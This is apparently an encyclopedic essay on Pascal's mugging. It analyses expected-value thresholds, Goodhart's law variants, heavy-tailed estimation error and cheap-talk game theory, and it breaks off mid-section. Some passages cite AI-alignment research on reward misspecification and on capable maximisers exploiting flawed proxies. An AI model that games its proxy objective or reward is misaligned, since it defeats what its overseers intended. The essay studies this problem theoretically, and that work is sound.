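# When one claimed payoff decides an expected-value calculation: manipulation, Goodhart's law and unverifiable claims

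## How can one claimed payoff decide an expected-value calculation?

Expected value is the standard way to put a single number on an option whose outcome is uncertain. One multiplies each possible payoff by its probability, adds the products, and picks the option with the largest total. One product can be larger than all the others combined, and it then determines the choice. If the payoff in that product is a claim that nobody can check, whoever makes the claim can determine the choice by stating a bigger number.

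Philosophers call the resulting problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger talks a strict expected-value maximiser out of his wallet. The problem resembles Goodhart's law, the observation, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once decisions depend on it. In a mugging, the measure is the computed expected value, and the goal is a choice worth making.

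### Expected value, credence and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the method with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, which she values at 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she values the outcome at 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is more than 4, she takes the umbrella.

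The 0.6 is her credence, the probability she gives to rain. The 0, 5 and 10 are utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome in units called utils or utiles. When payoffs are utilities, the sum is an expected utility. Utility need not rise in proportion to money, since a second thousand dollars usually matters less to a person than the first. As a later example shows, this is why a clever mugger stops talking about money.

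The size of a utility matters as well as its rank. The encyclopedia shows this by changing the walker's utilities to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a free, dry walk. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4, so she should leave it. Changing a single number can have the same effect. In the first set of utilities, raising only the free, dry walk from 10 to 13 lifts the score for leaving the umbrella to 5.2, which is enough to win. The tipping point is 12.5. If the chance of a dry day were 1 in 1,000, the tipping point would be 5,000. As long as that chance is above zero, a large enough utility for the free, dry walk makes leaving the umbrella the better choice.

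This isn't a problem for the walker, because she sets the 10 herself and knows how much she likes to walk with her hands free, but it becomes one when someone else supplies the number.

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on its rivals, which also lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to it. Its defenders mainly argue that maximising expected utility is a good policy in the long run. They also cite theorems showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain constraints already acts like a maximiser. Given this support, a case in which the theory leads to a plainly foolish choice deserves some attention.

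### A machine and a philosopher

*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the name "Pascal's mugging" and the first such case with a finite payoff. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the demand is refused.

The arrows are mathematical shorthand, and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3^3 is 27. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and it has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The stranger's number, which takes about a second to say, has one more arrow than that.

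Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that reasons by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Under this rule, the prior of a hypothesis (its probability before the evidence comes in) halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. The stranger's story is complicated, with a simulated universe and an operator outside it, so its prior is extremely small. But the number of victims can be written in short notation, so it adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A claimant can therefore make the threat vastly larger while barely lowering its prior. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

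A person would laugh and keep the five dollars. Yudkowsky argued that a machine follows its code as written, so if the code only computes this sum, nothing else in it can reject an absurd result. He wrote that he would rather doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay, but he could not say which principle justified refusing, and he asked any philosophers among his readers for help.

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) rewrote the case as a three-page dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun, and made the listener's assumptions explicit. The mugger proposes that Pascal hand over his wallet tonight and get double its value back tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when offered ten times its value. Asked for the probability that the mugger will keep his word, Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger promises 2,000 times the wallet's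 value.

Pascal has a good reply to this. His wallet holds 10 livres, so refusing is correct if he gives the promise of 20,000 livres less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being kept. He might give a promise of 100 livres a chance of 1 in 1,000, but he would rate a promise of 20,000 much lower because he doubts that the man has that much money. At this point, the calculation therefore favors refusing.

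The mugger then offers utility instead of money. He gets Pascal to confirm that he maximises expected utility, that he measures utility in happy days of life, that twice as many days are always exactly twice as good, and that his utility has no upper limit. The mugger says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives a probability of one in a quadrillion that the mugger has these powers. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also keep any promise he might make tonight, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, and this answer leads him to hand over his wallet.

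Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, or 1 util. At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would also be worth 1 util in expectation, so the deal would be exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 utils in expectation, or 99 after subtracting the 10 livres. The mugger calls this a surplus of "nearly 100 Utils". Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and pays.

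The long-run argument for maximising gives Pascal little reason to do so. Suppose that someone offered him an independent deal on these odds every second for eighty years, and that he took every one. His chance of ever collecting would be about 1 in 4 million, so he would almost certainly never get the average payoff that the argument appeals to. A defender of Pascal's choice therefore has to rely on the theorems instead.

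### The threshold

The dialogue needs only three quantities. Let c be the price the claimant asks, N the payoff he states, and p the agent's credence that paying will bring that payoff about. Compared with refusing, paying is worth

p × N − c.

An expected-utility maximiser therefore pays whenever N is greater than c/p. In Bostrom's example, c is 1 and p is one in 10 quadrillion, so the threshold is 10 quadrillion, the mugger's fair deal.

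For any credence p above zero, the threshold c/p is finite, so the claimant can always promise a payoff that exceeds it. If the agent becomes ten times more sceptical, the threshold rises tenfold, and the claimant can add a zero to his promise. He can do this freely because he does not have to own what he promises, and nobody can check tonight whether he will deliver it tomorrow.

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009), in the same issue, reduces the exchange to a game. The first player names a number n, the second names a number m, and the second wins if m times 1/n is greater than 1. Pascal is the first player when he announces his credence. Few people would agree to play first, since the second player only has to pick a number larger than n.

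Keeping p secret would have helped Pascal very little. A claimant who does not know p can overshoot, because a number a trillion times too large is as easy to state as one that barely suffices. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson make a related observation about arguments for religious belief. Any real audience is finite, so it contains a smallest positive credence, and one sufficiently large finite payoff will persuade everyone whose credence is positive.

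A larger demand does not protect the agent either. If c doubles, the threshold doubles too, and the claimant can meet it by claiming twice the payoff. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, points out that the mugger could just as well ask his victim to join a cult or help bomb some buildings.

Here p is the probability of the payoff if the agent pays, minus its probability if he refuses. A reader objected under Yudkowsky's post that the stranger might just as well kill his victims because he got the money, so the two possibilities cancel. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. That is a weak reason to expect a difference, but it is enough for the mugger's argument. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the difference would dominate the calculation unless the two probabilities matched almost perfectly, and there is no obvious reason why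 they should.

The same arithmetic applies before anyone has made a claim. Hájek and Jackson note that a silent passer-by might be a secret benefactor who would repay your wallet a quadrillion times over, so a strict maximiser has some reason to hand it to him. But he might equally punish you for it. They say it is hard to see how the sum will turn out once it includes all such possibilities. A spoken claim decides the calculation by making one possibility a little more probable than its opposite, and the speaker chooses which one.

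### When credence depends on the claim

The derivation so far holds p fixed while N grows, which Pascal refused to do when the offer was in livres. Baumann noticed that the mugger does not object to this refusal. The mugger instead asks for one figure to cover every possible promise.

So write the credence as p(N), the probability the agent gives to a claim of size N after hearing it. At price c, the agent refuses a claim of size N if N × p(N) is no greater than c. Words alone cannot move him if this is true for every N:

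N × p(N) ≤ c for all N.

The credence p(N) must never exceed c/N. It can start far below that limit and at first fall more slowly than 1/N. For example, Pascal's credence of 1 in 1,000 in a tenfold return is far below the 1 in 10 at which he would have been indifferent. But N has no upper limit, so credence must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/N.

An example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose someone must give up 1 util in return for a promise of 10 utils, and has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the promise will be kept, which is roughly where Pascal begins. The promise then grows to a million utils.

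| How credence falls as N grows | p(N) at N = 1,000,000 | N × p(N) | Can a larger claim extract the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes, above N = 1,000 |
| In proportion to 1/√N | about 1 in 316,000 | about 3.2 | Yes, above N = 100,000 |
| In proportion to 1/N | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | No |
| In proportion to 1/N² | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0000001 | No |

The agent in the second row grows more suspicious with each zero added to the promised reward, but he still gives the claimant the util once the promise is a hundred times larger than the first agent needed. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an agent is open to some mugging if and only if his credence shrinks more slowly than the reward grows.

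In the third row, the product stays at 0.01 util however large the claim becomes, so a claimant cannot get more by exaggerating. But one who asks for less than 0.01 util will still get it. Whether this is a full defence depends on how many such claimants there are.

Bostrom's Pascal breaks the condition. His one in 10 quadrillion is a credence that the mugger will deliver on any promise at all. If that hypothesis is true, the mugger will deliver on each particular promise, so Pascal's credence in a particular promise, p(N), must be at least one in 10 quadrillion. The condition's upper limit on p(N) falls towards zero as N grows, so it eventually drops below that constant minimum.

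*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that nobody can coherently hold such a floor, because the probabilities of infinitely many possible offers, each of them positive, would have no sensible total. The argument fails because those probabilities would have to add up to no more than 1 only if at most one of the promises could be good. An Operator with unlimited powers would keep all of them, so Pascal's figure is consistent, however unwise it may be.

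That leaves Pascal two ways to get rid of the floor. He can give the unlimited hypothesis a credence of exactly zero. Many philosophers would object, because they accept regularity, a constraint Hájek and Jackson discuss, which says that only impossibilities get probability zero. An Operator of the Seventh Dimension is ridiculous, but it is harder to show that he is impossible. Or Pascal can treat the size of the promise as evidence and trust the man less as the number grows. He should then no longer use the figure he gave before he heard the offer.

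Neither way of meeting the condition is automatic. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that utilities grow faster than probabilities shrink for a broad class of agents that keep every computable hypothesis open and have no ceiling on utility. To meet the condition, an agent must rely on its priors, on what it knows about claimants, or on a change to its utilities.

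### Infinite payoffs and ordinary large stakes

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should bet on God's existence because the reward, if God exists, is infinite. The two are easy to confuse, but their arithmetic is quite different. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) lists them as separate problems for expected value.

With an infinite payoff, there is no threshold. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so a credence of one in a quadrillion gives the same expected value as a credence of one half. Lowering the credence doesn't help unless it reaches zero, so the condition on N × p(N) is irrelevant here. Some philosophers have tried infinitesimal credences, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

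An infinite payoff also undermines the argument that uses it. Hájek and Jackson describe a person who lets a coin toss decide whether to wager for God. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering, and so does wagering only after winning a one-in-a-million lottery. The wager's own premises therefore don't require anyone to choose it over the coin. The standard axioms of expected utility also exclude infinite utilities. Finally, there are many possible gods, including Yudkowsky's "Professor God", who admits only atheists to Heaven, and if every reward is infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel.

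All of these replies fail against a finite payoff. If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to pay for 1,000 quadrillion days, he halves his expected gain, so he does strictly better by simply paying. Two rival finite claims cancel only if probability times payoff is equal for both. In Bostrom's story, Pascal admits to doubts about the mathematics of infinity just before he pays, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

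The other, more common confusion is to use the phrase "Pascal's mugging" for almost any argument in which the stakes are huge and the odds are poor, as people now do. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a bastardised version and reserves the name for the case where, however low a probability one gives, somebody can always choose a payoff large enough to outweigh it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging likewise says that the problem does not appear to affect the value of "high-stakes" causes as such.

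This seems right, and the threshold suggests a simple test, which is whether the payoff can be raised to offset a fall in the agent's credence. A homeowner who insures against fire faces a large loss at a modest probability, and her house does not become more valuable if she learns that fires are rarer than she thought. Hájek and Jackson borrow a stranger example from Kaczmarek, in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if you give her your wallet and it then snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying seems at least more reasonable here than in the alley, although the chance of snow is astronomically small. So a small probability alone does not make the alley case suspicious.

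A mugging by Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, falls in between. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming, that the brewery whose ale he is drinking also makes the only vaccine, and that the price of one more pint will keep the factory's lights on. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for the whole. The payoff is ten quadrillion future lives. So the pint saves ten lives in expectation, and he buys it. When he objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, the figure drops to a tenth of a life, which is still 2,000 days at the mugger's rate of 20,000 days to a life. (The dialogue makes it 200, but the slip does not matter.)

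The story about the brewery is as unfounded as any claim about the Seventh Dimension, but the ten quadrillion comes from published estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable and how many people could live on it. Pascal checks these estimates online before he agrees. They set a ceiling on N that this mugger did not choose. If Pascal had answered one in a septillion, the pint would have been worth about seventeen seconds of a single life, and the mugger could not have offered him a bigger future to make up for it.

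## Is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%. Accountants soon arrange the banks' balance sheets to produce the highest reserve figure they legally can, and the regulator then learns less from that figure about whether a bank is sound.

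Pascal's calculation also has a goal, the expected value that his evidence supports, and a proxy, the figure he calculates. The stated payoff N is one input to that figure, just as a line on the balance sheet is one input to the reserve ratio. In both cases, someone with an interest in the result supplies the input.

The goal has to be this narrow. "A choice worth making" is adequate only as a first sketch, because people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about which choices are worth making. Under that description, every objection to expected value would become a case of Goodhart's law.

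With the goal fixed in this way, we can calculate how large the failure is. Pascal valued the promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days at 100 utils. Suppose his evidence supported a credence of only one in a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) for a promise of that size. The supported value would then be a millionth of a util, and the proxy would be too high by a factor of 100 million.

### The four variants

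In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal, so he accepts only states of the world in which the proxy exceeds a threshold. Pascal fits the regulator's role because he accepts an offer when his calculated expected value exceeds its price. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

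Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for a high error, so the goal will predictably fall short of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It affects every expected-value calculation that uses rough numbers, and it produces the optimizer's curse. But it can happen without a mugger, and ordinary noise would not turn a millionth of a util into 100. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to the taxonomy, doubts that the original law was about this kind of error.

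The extremal variant fits much better. In this variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the range people have observed, but selection then pushes into a range where the relationship no longer holds. One cause is a simplified model that omits terms too small to notice under ordinary conditions. Pascal's fixed credence in the mugger's powers is such a model. It adds only two quadrillionths of a util to his sum for a promise of 20 happy days, so no everyday decision could have shown him that it was wrong. When the promise is 1,000 quadrillion days, it adds 100 utils and decides the calculation.

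Another cause is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Promises may have a similar limit. Among merchants and lenders, a larger promise usually means a larger return, but this stops being true somewhere beyond what any person could own. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, compares moving from regressional to extremal Goodhart with moving from interpolating within one's data to extrapolating beyond it. It adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes so sharply.

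Causal Goodhart requires the regulator himself to interfere. For example, someone might use a good model of wind speeds to place windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher might raise his pupils' scores by altering the recorded scores. Pascal doesn't interfere in this way, but he would if he went back and asked the mugger for a bigger promise in order to raise the expected value.

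Manheim and Garrabrant call a Goodhart effect adversarial when someone else manipulates the measure. The mugging clearly fits this description, because the mugger wants the wallet, asks Pascal how he decides, and then makes an offer that scores well under that rule. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a paper on scoring people's reports, draws the line differently and describes the shift in an agent's reports once he knows the scoring rule as causal Goodhart. The mugging also resembles Campbell's law, which says that using a social indicator to make decisions creates pressure to corrupt it. If Pascal became known for paying, he might also face what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

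*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The objection has some merit, because Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms. Calling a case adversarial therefore doesn't specify which mechanism is involved. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger uses the extremal one, by raising the offer to a size at which a credence that is harmless for ordinary offers does harm.

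The mugging still differs in one way from Goodhart's own case, which was a regularity that holds for a while and then breaks down under pressure. A mugger can succeed on the first attempt, because the relationship between Pascal's figure and his evidence breaks down as N grows, whether or not there have been earlier muggings.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. It can apply even when nobody means any harm. A search for the highest value of a proxy tends to end at options that the proxy overrates, because overrated options are common among the highest values. Arbital compares the searcher to a genie that finds the loopholes in a wish just by looking for very large numbers.

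A formula might correctly value all but one of a million options and overrate that one a trillionfold. Someone who picks at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the overrated option, but a maximiser, who always picks the highest-rated option, will almost certainly choose it. A larger set gives the maximiser more mistakes to find. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for artificial agents. Unless the designers specify the proxy for their goal in astronomical detail, a sufficiently capable maximiser does worse than a policy that uses no information about the goal. An agent with sufficiently limited abilities can still benefit from the proxy.

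Pascal barely searches, since he only has to choose between paying and refusing. The mugger does the searching, trying one offer after another until he discovers that Pascal's credence doesn't fall below a certain level when the offer is in happy days.

Yudkowsky's machine could choose badly even without a mugger. When one product of probability and payoff outweighs the rest of its sum, adding the products has much the same effect as searching for the largest one, and the machine's choice depends on a single hypothesis that it may have badly overrated.

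A sceptical prior is the obvious way to discount very high estimates, but Arbital warns that a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the prior. Pascal's floor of one in 10 quadrillion is such a flaw, even though it sounds very sceptical and he presumably meant it to be.

The article acknowledges that nobody had yet written out convincingly when the curse applies. It includes a counterexample from Garrabrant in which the goal and the proxy are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution. In that case, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet for a high goal value, and probably a very good one.

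### What a high estimate is evidence of

Whether Garrabrant's comforting result holds depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. Let V be the agent's estimate of an option, U the option's true value and E an error that is independent of U, so that

V = U + E.

The agent sees only V and wants to know what U to expect.

Suppose first that U and E both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution, the expected value of each, given their total V, is V/2. If the estimate is 10, the expected true value is 5, and if the estimate is 100, it is 50. The estimates are twice as high as they should be, but it still makes sense to choose the option with the highest one.

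Suppose instead that E follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavy tails. A standard normal error exceeds 10 less than once in a hundred billion trillion draws, while a standard Cauchy error does so about once in 32. For large estimates, the expected true value is now roughly 2/V.

This follows from the shape of the Cauchy distribution's tail, where the density falls in proportion to 1/E². If the true value is u, the error must be V − u, and its density is proportional to 1/(V − u)². When u is small compared with V, that is close to (1/V²) × (1 + 2u/V). Seeing the estimate therefore multiplies the weight on each true value u by about 1 + 2u/V, which very slightly favours higher values. Since U had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its mean rises to about 2/V.

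| Estimate V | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy error, the expected true value peaks at about 0.75, when the estimate is near 2.5, and falls as the estimate rises further. A true value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than one near 0, but an error of 10 is only about 100 times less likely than one near 0. Nearly every option with an estimate of 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a large error.

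The Cauchy column looks closer to Pascal's situation. The mugger can enlarge his promise without any effort, so he can introduce an error of any size into the calculation, while the benefits that strangers actually give in exchange for wallets are presumably modest. If so, a calculated gain of 100 utils is stronger evidence of an error than of a real gain of that size.

### The theorems and what they assume

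*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result that covers this example. The paper is about training language models on imperfect rewards, but two of its theorems apply to any quantity estimated with an independent error. Both theorems concern cases where the estimate exceeds a threshold, and describe what happens as that threshold rises without limit.

One theorem has three conditions besides independence. The true value must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. It implies that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them usually makes up nearly all of it. Finally, the true value's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. Under these conditions, the expected true value returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises,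 which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Normal value with Cauchy error meets all three conditions, and the limit is 0. In the companion theorem, the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, so the expected true value grows without bound.

A return to the average leaves Pascal worse off than a random choice would, because he pays 10 livres for his choice and a random choice is free. Without that payment, "catastrophic" might sound too strong. When the errors are independent, selecting for a high estimate never lowers the expected true value below that of a random choice, because a higher true value always makes a high estimate more likely.

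In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between estimate and goal among the options with the highest estimates. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If instead the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law (its density falls as a fixed power of its size), stricter selection first raises the expected goal, then lowers it back to its average across all options, and the correlation becomes negative along the way. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

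They also draw a rule of thumb from this for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These power-law results assume an exponent above 3, which keeps the variance finite, so they don't cover the Cauchy distribution, which has an exponent of 2.

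Their most useful theorem for Pascal's mugging assumes that both the goal and the error have power-law tails. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between estimate and goal among the top-rated options approaches 1, and the most extreme estimates become excellent guides to the goal. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative. A person who believes that the world contains a few real opportunities of enormous value therefore has a reason to take some enormous estimates seriously. One could argue that the ten quadrillion future lives in Balfour's pub belong to the tail of the goal, because that number came from published research, whereas the number of happy days comes only from the Operator's own claim.

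All of these results treat the error as independent of the goal, and with a liar it isn't.

A bank's accountants have the most to hide when the bank is weak, so the error in its reported reserves grows as it weakens. Likewise, a mugger overstates the payoff most when he has nothing to deliver.

This kind of dependence can make the outcome much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

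Even light tails are no protection. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, and the estimate is exact unless the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. Very high estimates then come almost entirely from that middle band, so the expected true value stops growing. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, since a higher value within the band leaves less for the error to make up, but their point survives.)

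Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence directly. Let the goal and the error be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance k. When the estimate is high, the expected goal is about

(a + k) / (a + b + 2k)

times the estimate. With equal variances this is one half, as in the table. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive, and they call the result "benign" because the goal keeps growing even as its correlation with the estimate fades. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and k = −1.5, it is −0.25, and an estimate of 10 points to a true value of −2.5. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors accompany low goals. There the expected goal falls to 0, the lowest value it can take, from an ordinary average of 1.

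Limiting the search can help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers an agent that draws n options from a fixed source and takes the one with the highest score. For a class of moderately heavy tails, which excludes the Cauchy distribution, the score can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of n, which rules out severe catastrophic Goodhart. But a mugger doesn't draw from a fixed source, and he can name a figure that no feasible number of draws would produce. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that their own settings contain no malicious player either and leave that case to future work.

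### A bad estimate or a bad decision theory?

An ideal reasoner would not have the problem these theorems describe. It would know how U and E are distributed, so on seeing a raw estimate of 10 it would report 5 in the normal case and 0.2 in the Cauchy case. Its reports would be right on average. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point about regressional Goodhart, which it describes as the easiest form to beat because you can "just use Bayes!" In the Cauchy example, the ideal report never rises above about 0.75, so this reasoner would not give up 1 util however large the raw estimate was.

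The ideal reasoner's expected value is therefore the goal itself, as defined at the start, rather than a proxy for it. Anyone who calls Pascal's mugging a Goodhart failure must hold that Pascal's probability of one in 10 quadrillion is higher than his evidence supports for a promise of that size.

One can deny this. Perhaps the evidence does support a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, because nothing Pascal knows counts more strongly than that against an Operator who keeps every promise. In that case the deal is worth 99 utils after subtracting the price, Pascal has calculated correctly, and the ideal reasoner would also hand over its wallet. Anyone who still finds this absurd is objecting to the decision theory, either to the rule of maximising expected utility or to unbounded utilities. De Blanc's theorem gives this objection some support, since the agents it covers run into trouble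 even when they calculate correctly. Someone who blames the estimate can reply that those agents have the wrong priors.

The two complaints are easier to separate without a claimant. In a hypothetical lottery, a machine that engineers have inspected and found to be fair draws one number out of 10 quadrillion. A player gives up one happy day for a ticket, and the prize is 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which an auditor has confirmed exist. On Pascal's utilities the ticket is worth exactly as much as the mugger's deal, but there is no liar and hardly any room for error. Someone who would buy the ticket but refuse the mugger objects to the estimate, while someone who would refuse both objects to the decision theory. More accurate credences will not change the second person's mind.

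Arbital's version of Goodhart's Curse covers both complaints. It distinguishes what people truly value, the formal target they give an agent, and the agent's current estimate of that target. As the agent learns, its estimate gets closer to the target, but the target gets no closer to what people value. A person who refuses the lottery ticket could say that unbounded expected utility is a faulty target. That is coherent, but it would let anyone call a theory they reject an instance of Goodhart's law, and it obscures what Pascal ought to do next. He needs better priors or a better understanding of muggers if his credence is too high, but if it is correct, he has to pay or take back one of the assumptions that the mugger got him to confirm.

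## What changes when the claimant wants a particular answer?

The mugger wants Pascal's wallet whether or not he has any powers. Pascal assigns the mugger's claim a tiny probability but otherwise treats it like a reading from an unreliable instrument. But the mugger, unlike an instrument, chooses what to say for its effect on Pascal, and he would say the same thing if it were false.

Economists have studied how people communicate information when they care how the listener will use it. The results give Pascal good reason to lower his credence, though not always by enough to change his decision.

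### Talk that costs nothing

A message is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie. A firm deciding whether to publish its audited accounts is an example of verifiable disclosure, while the mugger's claim is plainly cheap talk.

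Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk is sometimes credible but doesn't generally lead to efficient results. In their example, Sally, whose ability is either high or low, applies to Rayco, an employer that can offer her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be miserable in a job that is too hard for her and bored in one that is too easy, she has no reason to lie about her ability. But if she would take the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, Rayco learns nothing when she says her ability is high.

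Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between these extremes. Their sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the two want somewhat different responses to it. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose a builder knows how many hours a repair will take, and every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The owner wants to approve exactly the right number of hours, but the builder would like ten more than the job needs. If the owner believed exact figures, the builder would add ten to each, so the owner can't trust them. But the builder can credibly say "short" or "long" if the dividing line is at 30 hours. The owner then approves 15 hours for a short job and 65 for a long one, the midpoints of the two ranges. A builder with a 20-hour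 job would like 30 hours, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so he admits the job is short. The example uses a standard version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. In this version, the builder's words carry less information the more his wishes differ from the owner's, and none once he wants 25 or more extra hours.

The mugger is worse than any builder, because the response he wants doesn't depend on the truth at all. Suppose that one message gets claimants paid more often than another. A claimant who can deliver will send the first message, since he wants the money. A claimant who can't deliver also wants the money, so he sends it too, and nobody sends the second. Write D for "this claimant can deliver" and m for what he says. By Bayes' rule,

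odds of D after m = odds of D before m × P(m | D) / P(m | not D).

If both kinds of claimant are equally likely to say m, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Honest claimants might still have some habit of speech that liars lack. The agent could learn from that habit only while it didn't affect whether she paid. If she started paying claimants because they had it, the liars would copy it.

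According to Wolitzky, every equilibrium is uninformative when a sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a game in which every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. Even with more than two actions, according to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), all the messages that senders use lead to the same action if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the truth and the receiver never randomises.

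Pascal therefore can't protect himself by asking better questions. If he asks the man whether he is really an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, an Operator and a robber pretending to be one will both say yes.

There are exceptions, but they don't help much here. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, each worth an unknown amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes, so she can truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A mugger who could grant either long life or wisdom might likewise tell Pascal which he does better, but a man who can grant neither could say the same thing.

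Conscience is another exception. Farrell and Rabin suggest that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie, and in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* messages regain some information if sending them is even slightly worse for one type of sender than for another. If one in ten people with nothing to deliver were too ashamed to claim otherwise, Pascal's credence would rise from one in 10 quadrillion to one in 9 quadrillion. For it to reach one half, shame would have to silence all but about one in 10 quadrillion of the people with nothing to deliver.

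Pascal shouldn't raise his credence because of the man's promise, since he would have heard it whether or not the man was a benefactor. He should keep the chance he already gave to meeting a benefactor among the people who approach him in alleys. This argument doesn't bring that chance down to zero.

### A known rule draws a crowd

So far, the number of liars has stayed fixed. But a rule for paying claimants also gives people a reason to become claimants.

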